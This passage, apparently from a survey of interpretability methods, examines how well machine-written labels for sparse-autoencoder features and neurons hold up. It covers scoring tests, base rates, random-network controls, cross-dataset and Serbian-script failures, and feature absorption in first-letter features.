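Simulation is slow because the judge predicts a number for every token, which matters when an autoencoder has millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the judge reads the label and a short text and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.

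The table compares these tests with simulation and with an even cheaper method, which turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers and measures their similarity. All costs except the last are for the language model Llama 70B as judge, with 100 texts per feature. For the last column, people rated how well 81 labels described about 700 texts.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
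|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cheapest form | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing agreed best with people and cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, but it can pass a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, explains that fuzzing marks random tokens in the silent texts. A random mark seldom lands on "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" would pass even if the feature responded to "stop" only after "don't". Detection can catch this mistake because some silent texts will contain "stop" in other phrases. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

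Specific labels score higher than vague ones. A feature labelled as firing on feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence scored 0.95 and 0.88 on the two tests. Another, whose label began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. Guessing would score about 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the labels depend on which examples the labelling model is shown. Labels written from only the strongest firings were concise and good at ruling out texts that don't activate the unit, but they missed many weaker firings. The labels covered more firings when the examples came from the whole range, though some were too broad to mean much. Researchers won't see this trade-off if they use only the strongest firings to both write and test labels.

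### Why a balanced test flatters a label

Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods using, for each feature, 100 texts where it fires and 100 where it does not. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer scored 0.866 on a test with ten of each. In ordinary text, the split is far from even.

Suppose a unit fires on 0.1% of texts, and a judge who knows only its label accepts 90% of the texts where it fires and wrongly accepts 5% of those where it doesn't.

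| | Balanced test | A million ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Firing texts accepted | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Silent texts accepted | 5 of 100 | 49,950 of 999,000 |
| Share of accepted texts on which the unit fires | 90 of 95, or 95% | 900 of 50,850, or 1.8% |

On the balanced test, the label correctly classifies about 185 of 200 texts, a score of 92.5%, but in ordinary text more than 98% of the texts it marks as firing are mistakes. Many features fire even more rarely. Paulo and colleagues put firing texts at less than 0.01% of the relevant total. At 0.01%, only about one in 550 of the texts marked as firing would be marked correctly.

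In the original example, at least half of the accepted texts are right only if the judge wrongly accepts no more than about 0.09% of silent texts. A test with 100 silent texts can't measure a rate that low. Even a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of silent texts would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 100.

Researchers balance the test because, on ordinary text, a judge that always answered "silent" would be right 99.9% of the time, which would make plain accuracy useless. Some of the 5% may come from a careless judge rather than a bad label. A balanced score can still rank two labels for the same unit, but it shows only that a label separates the unit's firings from a small sample of other text, not that text fitting the label will probably make the unit fire.

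### Choosing harder silent texts

A fix that takes less computation than testing millions of texts is to use *hard negatives*, which are silent texts that closely match the label. Suppose the word "stop" occurs in 1% of ordinary texts. For the "don't stop" feature, a judge given the label "the word 'stop'" would accept all 100 firing texts and about one of 100 random silent texts, for a score of 99.5%. If every silent text contained "stop" in some other phrase, the judge would accept all of those too, and the score would drop to 50%.

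Ma and colleagues (2025) criticized detection scoring for rewarding broad labels, as McCann (2026) describes in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. They proposed also testing labels on hard negatives, which are texts close in meaning to the ones that make a unit fire but that don't make it fire. These counterexamples can also go back to the labelling model so that it can revise its label. OpenAI had tried a version of this in 2023, when it asked GPT-4 to think up possible counterexamples and revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded, and scores went up. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank a label that has survived hard negatives above one that only predicts firings on new text, and they rank a label based only on selected firing examples lowest.

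Another approach is to give the whole investigation to an agent, a language model that can run experiments. *SAGE* (2025) describes one that keeps several candidate labels for a feature and revises them as it tests each against the autoencoder. Having several candidates helps when a feature has more than one trigger. An earlier agent, MAIA, did something similar for image networks and could generate and edit pictures. Its developers built artificial neurons whose true labels they knew. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those from an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to human-written ones.

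Writing new text from a label is also a good way to expose a bad label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's label connected with instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. A more specific label named the programming language Dart and some of its components, and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both are showcase examples, so they are weak evidence of how often published labels fail this badly. The test can also miss part of what a feature detects. If a feature fires on both Dart and cookery but its label mentions only Dart, texts written from the label will seem to confirm it, and the test won't reveal that the feature also fires on cookery.

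### Transluce's labels for Llama

The largest improvement on OpenAI's original project came from writing many labels for each neuron and keeping the best. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Transluce, a research organisation. A model wrote 25 candidate labels per neuron, each from a different selection of the examples that activated it most. They trained a simulator to predict the neuron's activations from each label, and kept the label whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations. At about $0.046 a neuron, labelling the whole model would cost roughly $21,000.

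Candidate labels for the same neuron could differ widely. For one neuron, five candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron's top examples included English, Russian and Italian text with little in common except those letters. A method that wrote only one label per neuron could easily have produced the low-scoring one.

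Llama's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so each neuron got a label for each sign. One neuron had its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. Labeling each sign separately still leaves some of the mixing that Gerstner and Schütze described, because a positive activation can be the product of two positive numbers or two negative ones.

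The machine-written labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. In 2023 GPT-4 had still done worse than people. But the comparison favours the machine-written labels, because they were selected for scoring well on this same measure and the human ones were not. The test also used 20 excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly and only five random texts. A label that wrongly accepts 5% of the texts on which the neuron doesn't fire has a 77% chance of making no mistakes on five random ones. The fair conclusion is that the machine-written labels are about as good as human ones at predicting a neuron's strongest firings, which is also how Choi and colleagues describe their quality.

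### Labels without firing contexts

Some newer methods don't search for existing texts that make a feature fire. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write texts that match a feature's direction as closely as possible, and has another model label the feature from those texts. The generated texts were too similar to each other, and labels based on them matched only 38% of new texts on which the feature fired, compared with 71% for labels based on real text. For about 11% of features, the model failed to write any text that made the feature fire.

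In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to a language model's internal values while it processes a fixed request for a description, and train the model's later layers to answer with the feature's label. They used up to 48,000 existing labels from Neuronpedia as training answers. They then tested the model on features left out of training, and had a judge decide whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's.

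At layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of 1,000 features that had passed a strict filter for clear meaning, and for 80.5% of a smaller group that the autoencoder's training had given priority. The figures were about 25% and 52% at layer 53, and at most 7% and 11% at layer 22 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't establish that either label is correct. Neuronpedia's labels come from top activating examples, and a model trained on them may well learn their mistakes. Even so, 56% agreement from the direction alone shows that the direction carries a lot of information about what the feature responds to.

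### A score that needs no label

A researcher may only want to know whether a unit responds to one kind of thing, whatever its name. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), measure this for image networks by asking how similar the pictures are that activate a unit. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is then an average over all pairs of pictures, n and m:

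sum of (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) ÷ sum of (aₙ × aₘ),

where aₙ is the rescaled activation on picture n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two pictures according to a separate image network.

A unit might have activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots, 0.1 on a picture of a phone, and 0 on everything else. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the phone picture, the score is about 0.75. If the unit's activation on the phone picture were 1 instead, the score would fall to about 0.35.

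Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. Participants saw the top pictures for two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

In CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, the best neuron in each tested layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored up to 1.00. This gap probably exaggerates how much more focused the features are. An ordinary neuron takes a middling value on most pictures, so after rescaling, nearly every picture counts towards its score, and it scores low even if its top pictures are all parrots. A feature that fired on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1. The score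 therefore partly measures sparsity. It also depends on how the separate network measures similarity, so a unit for an abstract idea such as "ownership" could look unfocused.

### Good scores from random networks

A unit can have an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing. McCann and Lamsiyah et al. both describe a control by Heap et al. (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In several of their settings, labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for trained transformers.

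An earlier sign of this came from Bricken and colleagues' transformer with shuffled weights, where many features fired on a single token. Random weights still turn different tokens into different lists of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a unit that fires on the token "span", and a judge can predict almost perfectly when it fires. The label is correct, but it describes a pattern that was in the text before the network processed it.

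In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, randomising parts of the autoencoder and leaving the language model unchanged. McCann reports that these random versions matched properly trained autoencoders on interpretability scores. Together, the two controls undercut the common argument that a high average score proves an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. Label scores can support that claim only if they are clearly higher than the same scores for a random network and a random autoencoder.

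Tests based on a feature's effects may do better here. Paulo and colleagues also wrote labels for a feature's effect on a model's output, and scored them by changing the feature while the model generated text. Features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly differently from those of a random one. Features with low-scoring labels based on firing contexts tended to score slightly better on this test, so a low score for such a label doesn't mean that the feature has no describable role.

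### One label for many features

Even a correct label may not pick out one feature. McCann examined the labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features in two small language models, as part of the *Sparse Feature Circuits* work. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, in 18 different places in the two models. (McCann's account of the data doesn't quite add up, since 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, less one duplicate, would make 746.)

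McCann measures the lost information in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label shared by n features is missing log₂ n of those bits, which is 0 for a unique label and about 6.7 for "plural nouns". The average loss across all features is 2.85 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven features.

Many of the features came from the same area of grammar, so a random sample would probably overlap less. McCann argues that machine-written labels must overlap even more, but did not test any. A shared label can also be accurate, since two features in different layers may both fire on plural nouns. But the researchers noted differences among the 101 features. Some fired mainly in algebra or scientific text, and one fired in several languages, so longer labels could have distinguished many of them.

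None of the usual scores would reveal the problem, because two features that fire on the same texts and have the same label get the same score, which can be high. McCann's simplest correction divides a label's score by the number of features that share it. This seems too crude, because it would cut the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label to about 1% of its value just because the network represents plural nouns in many places.

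McCann's other proposal is a better test. It compares each feature with the eight others that fire on the most similar sets of texts. The judge sees pairs of texts, one where only the original feature fires and one where only its neighbour does, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%. With four pairs per neighbour, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not yet run it with a language model as the judge.

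## A BERT neuron and Serbian text: labels that hold on one kind of text only

A label that distinguishes one feature from all the others can still fail on a different kind of text. The feature's top activating examples come from a particular collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of web pages, and the label may describe that collection as much as the feature. In 2021, researchers at Google found a neuron that seemed to have a different meaning in each collection they examined.

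### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text. The researchers used the marker's 768 values in the final layer as a summary of the sentence, and treated each value as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

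On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had little reason to doubt a label based on it.

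To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons, one dataset at a time. Two people judged whether each set shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They also judged sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons, and sets of ten random sentences. The judges knew which dataset they were reading but not how the sentences had been chosen.

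| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random directions were as easy to name as the neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random mixture of neurons to represent one concept. So a clear pattern in a unit's top ten examples is very weak evidence that the unit detects that pattern.

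Across the four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average is less reliable than it appears, because one set of sentences can show several patterns. The counts for the separate datasets also add up to 25, which suggests that the study covered 25 sets of sentences from a smaller number of neurons.

### Where the patterns come from

A label can fail on other datasets partly because each dataset covers only a small part of what BERT can represent. A simple classifier could use a sentence's 768 values to identify its dataset with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic.

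A list of towns can mislead in a similar way. The easternmost towns in Britain are mostly on the coast of Norfolk and Suffolk, so someone who saw only that list might think that "east" meant "by the sea". A list of the easternmost towns in Austria wouldn't suggest this, because Austria has no coast.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely the top ten sentences resembled a group of near neighbours. Sets in which people saw a pattern matched better on average (0.026) than sets in which they saw none (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that clustering accounts for every pattern.

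A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top-ten lists of many neurons. On Quora, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Several neurons therefore seemed to detect nested quotation marks. However, the labels still changed between datasets after the researchers removed the 10% of sentences furthest from the rest.

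The judges contributed too, since at least one of the two saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets. One judge recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept.

- A *global* concept becomes more common along a direction, wherever in BERT's space one starts.
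- A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

A label meant to hold on any text requires a global concept. To look for such concepts, the researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups, from lowest to highest activation of a neuron, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. They did this for 915 words and word pieces that were common in all four datasets. In each dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance.

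Only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four datasets. If the trends in different datasets were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.06%, so BERT seems to have some global directions. But most of the trends in one dataset did not hold in the others. The words with the most trends included "can", "is" and "that", which would not be very informative names for a neuron.

The main experiments covered one model, one layer and one position in each sentence, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. The neurons also take graded values on most sentences, which makes them hard to name simply. A later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), attributes the conflicting labels to subtle polysemanticity, with each dataset bringing out a different one of the neuron's meanings. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, because a direction that mixes several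 concepts will also have different top sentences in different regions.

### The same problem in image networks

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar effect in a network that recognises scenes. They labelled 123 neurons automatically, giving each the best match from the objects and parts marked in a set of pictures. They did this once with each of two picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 neurons got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

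This result probably had more to do with what the pictures contained than with a neuron that detected both pool tables and horses. If a neuron detected both, each label should also have scored reasonably well on the other collection, but the scores were usually below the method's normal cut-off. The contents of the collections did differ. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures similar to those the network was trained on. This makes sense for describing the network's usual behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the label will do on unusual pictures.

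### Telling a real difference from noise

Results for the same unit can also differ between two samples from one collection. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested labels for about 250 autoencoder features in each of two language models. In one experiment they varied the text collection, using general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. In another they drew new random examples from the same collection.

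The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. The share would be 1 if every feature kept its score and about 0 if the scores were not consistent at all. On the detection test for Pythia-160M, it was 0.15 when the collection changed and 0.18 when only the random examples changed. For the larger model, Apertus-8B, it was 0.41 when the collection changed and 0.07 when only the examples changed, so new examples from the same collection made the scores less consistent than a different collection did.

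A researcher who compares two collections should therefore also compare two samples from the same collection. Otherwise, a difference caused by the choice of examples may look like evidence that a feature is specific to one kind of text. Reading the labels doesn't solve this, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

### Changing only the script

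A new dataset changes the topic, style and vocabulary together, so it's hard to say which of them made a label fail. Serbian allows a more controlled test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one to the other without losing information (for example, "Београд" becomes "Beograd"), so the script changes while the words and their meaning stay the same.

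Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations that includes news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version came with a paraphrase and a random, unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers accepted or corrected them. They corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases, usually by changing a few words.

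The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. Karne recorded which features fired on the last token of each text. To compare two texts, he divided the number of features that fired on both by the number that fired on at least one. The last column below shows how many shared features each average implies if 22 features fire on each text, which is typical of a middle layer.

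| What differs between the texts | Average overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Script only | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording only | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language, with the same script and meaning | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it share more than twice as many features as an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. This is good evidence that some features respond to meaning across languages. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

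In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted languages such as Hindi into Latin letters. The romanised text and the original activated almost entirely different units. This does not necessarily contradict the large overlap between scripts that Karne found. Karne included every feature that fired, while Verma and colleagues looked only at units that fire mainly for one language, which leaves out any unit that follows meaning across all of them. Verma and colleagues' romanised text was also machine-made and probably rarer in training data than Serbian in either script.

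### What the labelled features missed

Karne then tested individual labels from Neuronpedia, in the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels. He chose features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, since these probably respond to its meaning. A language model removed features whose labels described something other than content, such as spelling or script. If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is accurate, its feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which the feature did not fire.

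| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. This ratio exaggerates the difference because Karne chose features that had already fired on English and Russian versions of the same sentence, so he treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds.

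The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because the selection used one text in each script. In layer 16, the features did about equally well in both scripts. In layer 53, they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The ratio was almost the same with labels from a second language model. It was also similar in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but smaller and less certain in the 1-billion-parameter one.

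For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some failures were in Latin script instead. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic but not in Latin.

Some misses occur on sentences that the label doesn't describe. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's top examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the label did not cover, so the label is incomplete even in English. For instance, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners'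 demands.

The test also covered only the last token, so a feature that fired earlier in the Serbian sentence would count as a miss. Another feature may have fired instead, as happened with the Arabic prefix "al-". The miss rates show that individual features are unreliable across languages and scripts, but the model may still have represented the sentence's meaning.

### The link with training data

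The features did best on the kinds of text that were probably most common in training. English makes up about 40 to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, while Russian makes up 6 to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian is written roughly 70% in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, according to a 2016 estimate. Averaged over the four layers, the miss rate rises from 10.1% for English to 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian in Latin script and 26.1% for Serbian in Cyrillic.

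This is only a correlation across four kinds of text, and Karne did not have figures for Gemma's training data. Gemma also splits Serbian Cyrillic into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two versions shared, but he measured this for all features, averaged over every layer. The splitting could still matter more for the labelled features in layer 53, where the gap between the scripts was largest.

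### Stating the range of a label

A label should list the kinds of text it was tested on. "Olympic athletes, tested on English and Russian news sentences" is more useful than "Olympic athletes", because readers then know not to assume that the feature works in Serbian. The label should also include the topic and style of the text, since the labels in the BERT study changed even though the text was mostly English.

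Researchers can find some of these limits by reading the top examples from each collection separately. Mixing the collections first can hide them. In the BERT study, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests a quick check: counting how many sources a unit's top examples come from. Each neuron it studied promotes a particular next token and had top examples from at least two parts of the Pile. Their labels are therefore less likely to describe only one source, but two sources still cover little of the text a model might process.

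How well a feature transfers may also depend on the task. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports only moderate losses when classifiers based on English features were used to detect toxic text in other languages. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found that features that detect whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently between datasets. Classifiers trained directly on the model's internal values also varied widely, so sparse autoencoders are probably not the only cause of the inconsistency. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that researchers need quantitative ways to predict how well a feature will generalise.

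## First-letter and watermelon features: units that stay silent when they should fire

A feature can miss part of what its label describes even when the language, topic and style stay the same. The Arabic-script feature, for example, missed the prefix "al-" in ordinary Arabic, where another feature fired instead. Reading only the contexts where a feature fired can't reveal such a gap, because the cases it missed aren't among them. To find the gap, a researcher needs texts that fit the label, chosen without checking whether the feature fires on them.

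### An S feature that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) used spelling to get such texts, since nobody can dispute which letter a word starts with. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and then a prompt with a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Every test word was a single token.

They also had to check that the model represents the first letter at all. For each letter they trained a *probe*, a classifier that takes all the numbers in the residual stream at the word and predicts whether the word starts with that letter. If the probe classifies a word correctly, the information is present, and a feature for that letter could in principle fire.

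The researchers then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, for the feature whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. For each letter, one or two features clearly stood out. None of the autoencoders had features that detected first letters as well as the probes did.

In layer 3, feature 6510 of an autoencoder with about 16,000 features seemed to detect words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

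Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the S feature did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

To see whether the model used this, Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. On "short", feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction along the S probe and ablated it again, the effect disappeared. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the first letter as well as the word. They call this *feature absorption*.

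Absorption makes features harder to label than ordinary feature splitting does. In another autoencoder, splitting produced one feature that fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words starting with a capital "L", and both are easy to label. An accurate label for feature 6510 would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and no one could guess the exceptions from the contexts where it fires.

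### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the residual stream contains p alone or p + c, but never c alone. An autoencoder can learn one feature for p and one for c, or one for p and one that points along p + c.

| Input | Separate features | With a combined feature |
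|---|---|---|
| p | General feature at 1 | General feature at 1 |
| p + c | General at 1, specific at 1 (total 2) | Combined feature at √2 (total about 1.41) |

Both versions rebuild every input exactly. The combined feature's activation is √2 because p + c has length √2 and a feature's direction must have length 1. On "short", the combined version has one active feature instead of two, and a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2. If training penalises total activation with weight λ, absorption lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ each time the word appears.

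The encoder can do this with simple weights. If the general feature's weights are p − c, its activation is 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. If the combined feature's weights are √2 × c, its activation is 0 on p and √2 on p + c.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which directions can have any length, so the combined feature needs an activation of only 1. In their version the penalty falls steadily as absorption goes from none to complete, so training would not settle partway. Absorption also helps autoencoders that limit the number of active features instead of penalising total activation, because they can use the freed place for another feature that reduces the error.

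Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that start with S, and 100 of them are "short". After a feature for "short" absorbs those cases, the general feature fires only on the other 900, so its sensitivity falls from 100% to 90%. If three more words each made up a tenth of the cases and were absorbed by their own features, sensitivity would drop to 60%. Specificity stays at 100% in both cases because the general feature never fires on a word that doesn't start with S.

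Testing a few extra words may not expose the problem either. Someone who tried ten random words from the 1,000 would have a 35% chance of missing the gap at "short". If the exception covered only 1% of cases, the chance of missing it would be 90%.

The researchers confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four perpendicular directions. One was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them all. The researchers then let one of the rare directions occur only together with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The feature for the common direction stopped firing whenever the two occurred together, which reduced its sensitivity to 80%.

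Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common direction varied slightly between inputs, its feature still fired alongside the rare direction, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. If the common direction's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature turned off completely. In another test, the rare direction appeared without the common one 5% of the time, and the common feature's activation fell to 0.67 when both were present. A partly absorbed feature therefore fires more weakly as well as less often, and a researcher who ignores weak activations will count some of its firings as misses.

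Some writers use the word "absorption" for almost the reverse. In *HiPACE* (2026), it means that one shared direction, such as "fruit", replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. This becomes the cheaper option when λ exceeds

α² × k ÷ (k − 1),

where k is the number of specific concepts present and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the shared direction. The formula balances two costs. Dropping the specific features adds kα² to the squared error but leaves one active feature instead of k, which saves (k − 1)λ. In that case the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.

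### How often it happens

To count cases, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter.

1. Find the feature that best detects the letter, or several features if adding more clearly improves the F1.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the model's preference for the correct letter.
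4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature's effect is far larger than any other's and that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several features. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so ablating features at the original word has little effect.

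Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and a smaller number they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely between letters. It was higher in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer active features per token. Both trends fit the derivation, since a larger autoencoder has room for a feature for "short", and a stronger push for sparsity increases the benefit of silencing the general feature.

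The absorption rate can be very high. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) applied the first-letter test to an autoencoder with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active on each token, and measured a rate of 0.49.

A researcher can reduce the misses by letting more features be active at once, but the features then become less specific. Across Gemma Scope, the first-letter features in the sparsest autoencoders were specific but not very sensitive, while those in the least sparse were sensitive but not very specific. The best average F1 came at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best setting differed from letter to letter.

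Researchers rarely want a feature for first letters, so it matters whether absorption also affects features for meaning. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature. Someone studying only the larger autoencoder could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

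### Testing a feature without naming it

The first-letter test needs a property whose correct answers are known in advance, and most features don't have one. Testing a feature against its label is easier, but if the feature stays silent when the label predicts it should fire, the label may simply be wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu avoid this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) by not writing a label.

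A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it fires. The language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote these texts after seeing 15 short examples on which the feature had fired, with the firing tokens marked. Ten were the strongest examples, and five came from across the feature's range of firing strengths. The model was told to make the new texts vary in the same ways as the examples.

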